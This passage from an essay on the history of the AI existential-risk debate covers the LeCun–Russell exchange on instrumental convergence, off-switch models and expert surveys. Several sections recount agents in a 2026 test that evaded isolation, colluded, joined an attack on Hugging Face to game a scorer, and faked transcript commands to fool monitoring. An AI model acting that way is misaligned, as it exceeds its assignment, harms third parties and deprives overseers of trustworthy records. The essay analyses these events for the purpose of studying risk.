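In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published a short article in Scientific American called "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and that intelligence does not create such a drive "any more than horns do". LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and other researchers replied in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread.

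The first objection came from a commenter named Elliot Olds, who wrote that people who worry about AI base their argument on instrumental convergence, not on AI craving power, and that he had never seen LeCun address this directly. Russell then made the point mathematically with a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that chooses actions to earn reward. In his example, a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and a button lets the robot disable the human first. The robot's best strategy is to press the button, which requires neither hatred nor a survival instinct.

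LeCun replied that he understood the argument perfectly well and considered it relevant only in a fantasy world. He gave five reasons:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself.
2. Nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.
3. Competent designers would keep a way to add new terms to the goal if the machine behaved badly.
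4. Even a superintelligent machine is open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
5. A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power.

He had said in the article that the drive would not arise, but here he allowed that it might and said that people could easily control it.

Zador questioned whether disabling the human was the best strategy, since other people might retaliate or might have built robots to protect themselves. Russell answered that it was the best strategy in the model he had defined, and that changing the model didn't refute him.

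A little algebra shows how these positions fit together. Let the coffee be worth 1 to the robot, and let p be the chance that the human switches it off first. If the robot leaves the human alone, it can expect 1 − p. If it presses the button it gets 1, so pressing is better whenever p is above zero, as Russell said. Now add Zador's retaliation, with a chance q of stopping the robot, and LeCun's safeguard, a penalty c for harming people. Pressing gives 1 − q − c, which is better only if

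p > q + c.

Russell was right about his model, but designers could, as his opponents said, build a machine with no incentive to press the button. It was still unclear whether people could reliably set c correctly, for every kind of harm, in a machine more capable than themselves.

In the thread, Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who thought the problem could be solved, asked why anyone would build machines that did not share human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied. He said engineers give a system a fixed objective and improve its ability to reach it, and cited social media systems that select posts to get the most clicks.

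Bengio then summarised both sides, who he thought disagreed about whether people could handle the mismatch between a machine's objective and what they want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success while Russell was not. He also raised a new worry, that some greedy person might release a dangerous system on purpose.

On clicks, LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximizing them several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his argument, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of people noticing a bad effect and fixing it.

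LeCun also doubted that the discussion could get much further without a design for an autonomous machine. He pointed out that the systems of the time learned in advance and then carried out their task without regard to the objective. That was largely true in 2019, but companies now sell AI agents that pursue goals over many steps. Near the end, he said he thought everyone agreed that nobody can foresee all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so when something goes wrong. The remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with an objective nobody could change. Bengio answered that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

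Alex Turner, who was trying to prove theorems about instrumental convergence at the time, called the debate "really, really confused" in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* and doubted that it had changed many minds. He thought the participants should have asked how probable it is that seeking power is the best strategy, given uncertainty about the machine's goal. That is a fair criticism of the mathematics, but the debate still got further than Drexler and Smalley's. Within one thread, the sceptics moved from denying that the drive would exist to saying how they would control it, and both sides could say what they still disagreed about.

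Far more people presumably read the magazine article than the comments. One reader of the preserved version called a Facebook thread a terrible format for public debate and said he would never have come across this one otherwise. As with Moriarty's letters on nanotechnology, the careful part of the argument took place where few outsiders would see it.

### Who filled the press

The sociologist Vassilis Galanos called Hawking, Musk and similar commentators "expanding experts", people with an undoubted reputation in one field who make pronouncements about another. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) followed their statements through the press from 2014 to 2018 and into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and found that AI experts were largely absent from these debates.

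Some AI experts did speak publicly. Russell helped write one of the first warnings, and Brooks, Ng and Etzioni all reached large audiences. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos suggested why others kept their distance, describing researchers in the older, logic-based tradition as wary of "AI winters", the periods when inflated promises led to a collapse in funding. Specialists in neural networks had long avoided the label "AI", partly because they feared unrealistic expectations. If Galanos is right, part of the silence came from worry about the field's reputation, as it did in cryobiology.

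*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives, and 12 percent mentioned Musk. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, examined thirty years of New York Times coverage and found more optimism than pessimism throughout, though worries about losing control of AI had grown in the years before the study.

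Both results suggest that newspaper readers were more likely to read about a new product than about doom. This imbalance differs from the one in the charge against the experts, where a claim's advocates are almost the only people talking.

The counts can't show much more than that. "Industry" covers both a salesman and LeCun, who worked for Facebook, so the share of industry sources isn't the share of non-experts. An article that mentions Musk may do so to disagree with him. Davis's arguments and Ng's joke would each count as one critical source. Most importantly, when an AI researcher is missing from an article, the counts don't show whether the researcher refused to comment, which would be non-engagement, or whether the reporter never asked, which would not.

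### When the experts spoke openly

Many leading researchers stated their views publicly after 2020, which makes those years a useful comparison. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament.

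The statement showed the public that some of the most respected people in the field were afraid, which is strong higher-order evidence. But it gave no reasons, so critics had nothing to rebut except the ranking.

Within weeks or months, four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, criticized the ranking in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They conceded that extinction by a rogue superintelligence was "not an impossibility". But they argued that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment, and that AI could do none of these by itself because it depends on people for power, chips and repairs. A fully automated economy would remove that dependence, they wrote, but people would see it coming and could step in at many "checkpoints". They also argued that making extinction a global priority would draw attention away from present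 harms such as surveillance and disinformation.

This rebuttal is much more detailed than anything Brooks or Ng had offered. It does not fully answer the most specific part of the advocates' case, because a machine with a reason to avoid interference would also have a reason to hide its actions until the checkpoints had passed. Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about distraction on the public a year later and found no consistent evidence for it, though they did not study regulators.

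Others argued about who benefits from the talk. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published the editorial against doomsday talk that Huw Price later answered. In a passage reposted by the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, the editors wrote that images of all-powerful machines encourage an arms race and investment in technology firms, and allow a narrow group of executives to dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, the institute's director, said that industry leaders' letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". She was accusing them of boundary work, and this time the accused were the people giving the warning. The editors may have been right about the effects, but a warning that suits a company can still be true, and in that passage they didn't say which step of the argument fails.

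Bengio and LeCun met again in a public debate, Bengio teamed with Tegmark and LeCun with Melanie Mitchell. In a forum discussion titled *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, one user recalled Mitchell dismissing the danger as "ungrounded speculation" because earlier fears had been overblown. Bengio had mediated in the 2019 thread and LeCun had listed points of agreement, but a stage debate with winners and losers gives participants no reason to do either.

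The disputes of 2025 and 2026 have been about prohibition. A statement published by the Future of Life Institute in 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and strong public support. It has collected about 134,000 signatures. In 2023, Richards and colleagues had asked why people didn't just stop AI research if the danger was plausible, and had expected most researchers to find the idea absurd. Many signers now accept something close to it. Under such a rule, an expert who says nothing would help to keep the ban in place, because development would have to wait for scientists to agree that it is safe.

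### Better arguments, more suspicion

Researchers engaged more with speculative AI claims after 2014. Davis, LeCun, Zador, Rossi and Richards's group all addressed the claim about goals, which AI researchers had hardly discussed before. Sceptics also became more precise. Ng said in 2015 that the problem was too distant to work on, while LeCun in 2019 and Richards's group in 2023 named the safeguards and warning signs they were counting on.

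It is less clear how far this improvement spread. Russell had told Etzioni's readers in 2016 that the risk did not require a malevolent or conscious machine. If answering weak arguments makes them fade, the idea that dangerous AI must be conscious should have become rare, at least among scholars. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable proportion tied the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar inner states. One paper supposed that an AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. Most of these papers took the danger seriously, so the weak argument had also persisted among advocates, more than a decade after Omohundro had shown they didn't need it.

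The review itself contains an error caused by suspicion. Bareis and colleagues describe a "polarized" debate and make a good case that many papers neglect who owns and runs AI systems. But they also name the investor Marc Andreessen among the proponents who spread alarm about existential risk, although he published a well-known attack on such alarm in 2023. They had grouped people by wealth and influence and overlooked what Andreessen had argued.

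Scholars have done little to sort good objections to the existential-risk argument from bad ones. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the argument's critics get extensive media coverage but much less academic attention. Many specialists may never have encountered the argument. Most of the AI experts in Severin Field's 2025 survey had never heard of instrumental convergence, which LeCun and Russell had debated in public six years earlier.

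## The arguments themselves

By 2020, some people who worked full time on AI risk thought nobody had properly checked the case for it. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, went through the classic arguments in a podcast interview that year and found them suggestive but full of gaps. He was surprised at how little published criticism of them there was, given that many people had chosen careers because of them.

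Tom Adamczewski described a related problem in his 2019 essay "A shift in arguments for AI risk". The older case, in Yudkowsky's writing and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, depended heavily on the idea of a sudden jump in ability that would put one machine far ahead of everybody before people could correct its mistakes. By the late 2010s, some leading safety researchers expected gradual progress and were still worried for other reasons, but few had set out those reasons as fully as Bostrom had set out his. A critic who spent months refuting his book might be answering an argument that many worried people no longer relied on.

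### Self-improvement

Good's argument has two premises. The first is that a machine better than people at designing AI can design a better machine, and the second is that its successor can do the same. Together they imply that ability keeps rising, but the rise need not be explosive, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Let A stand for ability, and suppose it grows at the rate

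dA/dt = kAʳ,

where k is a constant and r measures how much extra ability speeds up further progress. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the last. If the first takes a year, any number of further doublings would fit into less than three and a half years, until some physical limit intervened. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41 percent longer than the last, and nothing explodes. Good's premises are true in both cases.

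Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this step in 2008. The philosopher David Thorstad later argued at length that returns are too low for an explosion, in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", which he circulated as a working paper in 2022. He pointed out that ideas get harder to find. For example, doubling the density of computer chips came to require about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argued that the slowest part of a process sets its pace, so a brilliant machine might still have to wait for experiments or new chip factories.

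Some evidence about r is now available. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, which counts against Thorstad's argument.

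The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers are in much the same position as readers of the AAAI panel's 2009 report, who got the experts' verdict without the reasons, although this time they at least know that the reasons exist and that Anthropic removed them.

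We can't infer r from a one-off doubling of speed either. We need to know whether successive doublings of ability are taking less time. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time in METR's original plot at four months, and reports that METR found some abilities still improving exponentially in its November 2026 update. If doublings have become shorter, an r above 1 could be the cause, but companies have also been spending much more on chips and staff, which would shorten doublings even without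 self-improvement.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models passed that easy stretch some time ago, so their recent doublings are more impressive.

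Progress may still slow on work that nobody can check automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research depends mainly on choosing good questions, faster coding will help less than the time horizons suggest.

The worried side's case on this point is a good deal stronger than it was in 2008, when nobody could show that AI sped up AI research at all. The dispute now is about how much it does. Whether progress would become explosive still depends on the value of r, which nobody has measured.

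### From possible goals to likely ones

Advocates have often turned Bostrom's orthogonality thesis into a forecast:

1. A very intelligent machine could have almost any goal.
2. Most possible goals leave no room for what people value.
3. So a very intelligent machine will probably have a harmful goal.

The argument from orthogonality to dangerous goals only works if machines get their goals more or less at random. Builders mostly produce houses, even though most ways of stacking bricks don't make one. Garfinkel made this kind of objection in 2020. Engineers train a system, test it and change it if it behaves badly, so we can't learn much about the goals of the resulting systems by counting all possible goals. He also expected engineers to improve a system's goals along with its abilities, since a system that pursues the wrong thing is usually not much use. The best defence of the argument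 is that engineers can only correct behaviour they can see, and a machine might behave well in tests for the wrong reasons. But that is a claim about training methods, which orthogonality doesn't support.

In a 2021 paper, Vincent Müller, who had surveyed AI researchers with Bostrom, and Michael Cannon argued that the worried side's case has a different gap because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. The intelligence explosion requires human-like general intelligence, including the ability to reflect on one's goals, but the orthogonality thesis concerns only skill at reaching a given goal. A machine with general intelligence might question whether paperclips are worth making, and one with only the narrower skill might not be able to outwit everyone.

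Müller and Cannon were right to ask that "intelligence" keep one meaning throughout the argument, but people who worry about AI can meet that demand. A machine could be excellent at planning in every field, including the design of other machines, without ever questioning its goal. It could also reflect on its goal and judge it by the only standard it has, which is that same goal. Müller and Cannon therefore showed that the argument was careless, but not that its conclusion is false.

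Language models have changed the dispute. In 2014 Davis doubted that it would be difficult to make a machine follow human morality if the machine understood it. Some people who worry about AI now find the argument from bad goals weaker for a related reason. After AI Impacts posted ten short arguments for AI risk on a forum, one reader replied that this argument had been more compelling when it seemed hard to get machines to understand language. Today's models learn from human writing and already have a fairly sophisticated grasp of what people want.

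An incident in July 2026 showed how little that understanding can guarantee. OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer security tasks, some of which had mistakenly been made impossible, and had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could pass tasks they couldn't do. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined anyway.

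This supports the thesis Bostrom actually stated, because the agents understood what people wanted and did something else. It doesn't support the idea of a goal drawn from a vast range of alien possibilities, because the agents pursued a good score, which is close to what their developers had trained them to get. Russell warned in 2019 that engineers give machines the wrong objective and then make them good at reaching it. His argument has held up much better than the one based on the number of possible goals.

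### Power as a means

Omohundro argued that advanced agents will by default seek survival, resources and unchanged goals, because these help with almost any aim. But something can be useful for almost any goal and still not be worth pursuing. More money would help nearly everyone with nearly any plan, yet few people rob banks to get it. To show that agents would seek these things by default, one has to compare their options, including the risk of getting caught. Omohundro also assumes that the machine is an agent with goals about the future. In 2012, Karnofsky denied that it had to be one and proposed building tools that only give advice.

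Two attempts to make the argument exact had mixed results. Alex Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in certain simple environments, the best strategy for most reward functions keeps many options open. Turner has since warned against reading this as a forecast, because training doesn't produce perfectly optimal agents or draw rewards at random. In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. He found that such an agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, protect its present desires and give it more choices later. He found no similar lean towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the argument at best weakly supports a forecast of catastrophe.

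Gallow's result depends on random desires, much as the argument from bad goals does. Real systems are trained on particular tasks, so people can observe what they do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, listed the attack as an example of instrumental convergence and called it "exactly what has been predicted". He noted that, without being told to, many agents tried to gain knowledge and abilities of general use to themselves and the group, beyond what their own tasks required, and to tamper with the records of their own actions.

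Other details fit the prediction less well. Omohundro predicted that systems "of any design" would protect themselves, but some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and several of those volunteers ended their runs early. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists this willingness to help peers among five things that Cotra, one of the investigators, had got wrong beforehand. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in the tests also didn't take part. Those that looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task, so in this case the search for power began mostly when agents had no honest way to succeed.

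Cotra judged the attack "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. No scale exists for checking that figure. But people have now observed real systems seeking power as a means to other goals, which they had not when LeCun called such behavior relevant only to a fantasy world. Bostrom's claim about "many" agents is much better supported as a result, while the claim about "any" design looks weaker than before.

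### The off switch

The oldest sceptical argument is that people control the electricity. In a radio talk in 1951, Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, although he thought people's pride would still suffer. A machine that is off can do no harm, so on this view any danger lasts only until somebody turns the machine off.

The claim that people could turn off a dangerous machine assumes that someone will notice the danger in time. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, pointed out in the early 1960s that to turn a machine off effectively, one has to know whether the danger point has come. The claim also assumes that the machine won't interfere. Omohundro disputed this second assumption in 2007 with the example of a chess-playing robot, which would resist being turned off because it can't win games while it is off.

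In "The Off-Switch Game" (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at Berkeley, including Russell, showed that the robot's resistance depends on how sure it is of its goal. A robot is considering an action. It doesn't know how much the action is worth to the person in charge, and it cares only about that worth, U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person always decides correctly, the three choices are worth

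- E[U] for acting,
- 0 for switching off,
- E[max(U, 0)] for waiting,

where E means the average over the robot's uncertainty. The last is never smaller than the other two, because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6, so the robot leaves the switch alone. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting is worth 6 − 10ε, which is better than acting as long as the person errs less than 40 percent of the time. But if the robot puts the chance that the action is good at 99 percent, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10ε, so it should wait only if the person errs less than 1 percent of the time.

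The sceptics can take some comfort from this, since it proves that a machine can have a reason to let people switch it off. But it has that reason only if it cares about what people want, is unsure what that is, and thinks people are better judges of it. A confident machine with a fallible owner has no such reason, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that a trained system has the right kind of doubt.

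A stronger version of the sceptics' argument relies less on a single switch than on AI's dependence on people for power and chips. Richards and colleagues thought that a superintelligence would presumably recognise this dependence and try to preserve humanity. Here the sceptics assume, like the other side, that a machine protects whatever it needs for its goals. If so, it would also have a reason to become less dependent on people.

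The agents in the Hugging Face attack didn't take over any switch, and their runs ended. The problem was the one Wiener had described. The attack went on for days, and according to Mowshowitz, the agents had mostly stopped by the time they lost access. They were also working on ways to falsify their transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained faked commands, all on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool an automated check that OpenAI hadn't switched on, but Cotra points out that a person reviewing the case might have relied on the same transcripts. People could still turn these systems off in 2026, but they were worse at telling when they should than the argument requires.

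### Too far away to matter

Brooks and Ng argued from two premises: that human-level AI is many decades or centuries off, and that nothing useful can be done about it now.

Yampolskiy (2021) lists this objection under "Too Far" in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a catalogue of more than thirty objections, and gives two replies. Safety methods may take even longer to develop than the machines, in which case an early start is an advantage. The forecast could also be wrong, and the machines could come much sooner. Dafoe and Russell had made a similar case against Etzioni in 2016. Neither reply requires a forecast of its own, so anyone could have made them in 2014.

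The first premise has since lost its support. In January 2026 even Cotra, an AI forecaster who is worried about the technology, predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would rise only from about 5 hours to about 24 by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 66, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. In November the best public models reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

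Some sceptics now argue from data about real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the trend implied task lengths 33 times as long as those OpenAI recorded and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is large, but it doesn't make the danger distant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam also reports that task lengths inside OpenAI were growing more slowly than the forecasts. If they doubled only once a year, the gap would be about five years.

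A milder form of the argument does not rely on the premise that nothing useful can be done now. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, written by an AI researcher, accepts that the risk is "absolutely real" but considers it far enough off that work on both capabilities and safety should continue. This view about how fast to proceed depends on the forecast being right.

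### Machines without drives

The last argument is that people want to survive and dominate because they evolved to. Computers didn't evolve, so on this view they won't resist their owners unless someone programs them to. Brooks made a similar argument in 2014 when he wrote that a malevolent AI would need intentions, and LeCun and Zador made it the central argument of their 2019 article.

The premises are plausible, but a machine doesn't need a drive in order to resist. Omohundro had explained in 2007 that a goal is enough, and Russell makes the same point with his coffee robot. Yampolskiy adds that someone could deliberately build a dangerous machine with hostile aims, so the absence of natural drives is no protection. He thinks this makes it scientifically unsound to deny the risk. That is too strong, because a critic can accept that such a machine is possible and still doubt that anyone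 could make it powerful enough to threaten everybody.

The objection is now about language. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, complains that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures more important issues. That is reasonable advice about headlines. But Moody also describes agents that imitated a website administrator's username by swapping in a look-alike letter, and finds the incident worrying. Even without psychological words, we still have to explain what the agents did. The claim about drives may well be true of machines, but it is no longer reassuring, because in the Hugging Face case the pursuit of a test score was enough to produce deception and a break-in, with no sign of malice.

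### How long the rebuttals took

A rebuttal counts here if it identifies the step that fails and the reason it fails, whoever wrote it. People often made the sceptics' arguments in conversation or in the press, so earlier statements of some of them probably exist.

| Argument | First clear statement | First detailed rebuttal | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement is explosive | Good, 1959 | Hanson, 2008 | 49 |
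| Harmful goals are likely | Bostrom, 2012 | Davis, 2014 | 2 |
| Power-seeking is the default | Omohundro, 2007 | Karnofsky, 2012 | 5 |
| We can switch it off | Turing, 1951 | Omohundro, 2007 | 56 |
| It is too far away to matter | Brooks, 2014 | Dafoe and Russell, 2016 | 2 |
| Machines have no drives | Brooks, 2014 | Omohundro, 2007 | −7 |

The two long delays depend partly on where the count starts. Few people read Good's lecture, and McDermott answered within two years of Chalmers's numbered version of 2010. Wiener's remark about the danger point would cut the delay for the off switch to about ten years, if a few sentences are enough to count. In the last row, the answer came before Brooks's objection, so he could have looked it up.

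Once somebody had set out an argument clearly where specialists might see it, a rebuttal usually followed within about five years. That is quicker than the charge against the experts implies. But of the first rebuttals to the worried side, only Davis's came from a working AI researcher. Hanson was working as an economist and Karnofsky as a charity evaluator. No prominent AI researcher answered the power-seeking argument in detail until LeCun did in 2019, 12 years after Omohundro's paper. Philosophers took longer still: nine years for harmful goals, 17 for power-seeking and 63 for the intelligence explosion.

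### Why weak versions lasted

Expert silence may explain why weak arguments survived. Another possible explanation is that there was too little evidence to settle anything. Evidence mattered to the economist Joshua Gans, for example, who had doubted the paperclip story and argued that people should wait for signs of real harm before slowing AI down. After reading the Hugging Face investigation, he wrote in *It's worse* (Gans, 2026) that the moment to update had come, much faster than he had imagined. No rebuttal in 2015 could have prompted that update, because he was waiting for an event.

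A lack of evidence explains the dispute over self-improvement well, because r has to be measured. It is a poor explanation for the argument from harmful goals, because the step from "possible" to "likely" was already faulty in 2012, and a careful reader could have found the fault without data. The same is true of the claim about drives.

Short formats may also be to blame. Answering Ng's one-sentence comparison with Mars takes a paragraph. Price thought this was part of the trouble with public debate about risk. Everyone in science knows the phrase "correlation is not causation", which helps them catch a common mistake at once, but there was no such phrase for the rule that worse dangers deserve attention at lower probabilities, so he suggested "big bang, low bar".

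*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Torben Swoboda and colleagues, gives this explanation more support. Because critics had mostly made their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, Swoboda and colleagues wrote out some popular sceptical arguments as premises and conclusions. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms:

1. Talk of extinction raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future.
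2. If it does these things, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. So it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Laid out like this, the argument has an obvious weak point, which is that its first premise is about causes. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction was the reason. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. They also noted that more investment could pay for work on present and future harms alike. An editor with a page to spare could have asked for this evidence in 2023. (One of the six co-authors besides Swoboda works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the danger, so the sceptics' case got part of its most careful statement from the other camp.)

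Long works can also use key terms imprecisely. Müller and Cannon found that the argument in *Superintelligence*, a long book, uses "intelligence" in two different senses. Swoboda and colleagues found that both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they meant the same thing, in scholarly papers as well as in interviews.

Some arguments also survived after experts had fully engaged with them, which is the fact hardest to reconcile with the charge. In 2021 Yampolskiy was still listing the objections that AI could be switched off and that it would lack drives, fourteen years after Omohundro had answered them and two years after Russell and LeCun had argued about them in public. On the other side, Swoboda and colleagues summarised the case for worry in 2025 as a chain of argument that still included Good's intelligence explosion and Omohundro's instrumental goals, although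 Adamczewski had reported in 2019 that leading researchers were moving away from the explosion argument. Either the newer arguments had not reached the scholarly literature, or the older one had regained support as AI began to speed up research, or both.

An argument that persists after a rebuttal isn't always weak. The intelligence explosion argument persisted despite hundreds of pages from Hanson because neither side could establish the value of r. By contrast, defenders of the off-switch argument mostly repeated it without adding anything, and its persistence seems to have depended more on how many people had read the reply than on whether one existed. Yampolskiy's explanation for scepticism is that many sceptics are ignorant of the literature, have met only weak arguments or have careers at stake. These are all possible, but he measures the sceptics against a "scientific consensus" of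 the AI safety community, whose members mostly joined because they were already worried.

That community produced much of the best criticism of its own case. Garfinkel, Adamczewski and Turner all worked on the problem or took it seriously. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace set out to list the "holes" in the argument, starting with its first premise, that any superhuman system is likely to pursue goals. Grace runs AI Impacts, whose ten arguments each came with objections. One objection is that the case against competent machines with bad goals seems to apply equally to corporations, which haven't destroyed humanity. A reader answered that some corporations might well do so if nobody kept them in check.

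Other readers were more critical. One was worried about AI but thought that none of the ten arguments explained why. Another called the objections consistently bad and supplied better ones. That reader found some of these stronger than the arguments they answered, but admitted that this was hard to judge from inside a community devoted to promoting the other side. Outside experts could have helped because they had no loyalty to that community, although they would have been loyal to their own field, which the arguments seemed to implicate.

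## Surveys of experts

By 2012, few AI researchers had published an opinion on whether advanced AI could be dangerous. Thousands of others had written nothing, and the public could easily have concluded that they rejected the idea that it could be. Surveys can help check whether they did, because researchers can answer them in private.

### Early polls

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. He asked, among other things, about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie gave no exact counts, but if this summary is right, nearly half of those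 who answered told a colleague that the risk was substantial or overwhelming, at a time when hardly any of them wrote about it.

At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, the organisers asked the audience when machines would be able, at the earliest, to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 said in more than 50 years and 50 said never. Müller and Bostrom were the first to publish the results, which they got from the organisers. People who thought such machines were at least half a century away had little reason to write about their dangers. Someone who took AI researchers' silence in 2006 to mean "not soon" would have been right about most of this audience. The published votes don't show whether the audience also thought such machines would be safe.

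### The survey of 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom then ran their own survey of about 550 people in four groups. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They coined the term because they thought phrases like "singularity" would put some researchers off.

| Group | Replies | Even chance of such a machine by (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
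|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The overall figures depend heavily on attendees of the general intelligence conferences, who supplied 42 percent of the replies and had chosen to attend meetings about building human-level machines. The two groups at the bottom of the list are better evidence of what ordinary AI researchers think, and they thought catastrophe much less likely and expected a slower intelligence explosion. The median general intelligence researcher gave a 90 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of the arrival of high-level machine intelligence,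 while the median most-cited author gave 50 percent.

Even so, an estimate of 6 or 8 percent is far from a rejection. The AAAI panel had reported in 2009 that its members were sceptical overall about any large-scale loss of control. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 8 percent can fairly be called a sceptic, but a reader of the panel's report would probably have assumed a much lower figure.

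The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI since the 1960s and had spoken at one of the conferences, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, and he let them print his reply. He thought any talk of imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all work in AI, and even writing such a questionnaire was a waste of time. Most experts who explain their silence cite time or reputation, but Dreyfus also objected to the claim itself.

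If many sceptics felt as Dreyfus did, the survey made experts look more worried than they were. The invitation said that the results would appear in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which would have helped sceptics recognise what they were being asked to join. Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this bias by pressing 28 non-respondents to reply, but only three did. Two expected the machines earlier than their group had, and the third gave dates later than the group's median but earlier than its mean. Three people are too few to settle the matter, and anyone who felt as strongly as Dreyfus would presumably have refused again.

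### The AI Impacts surveys

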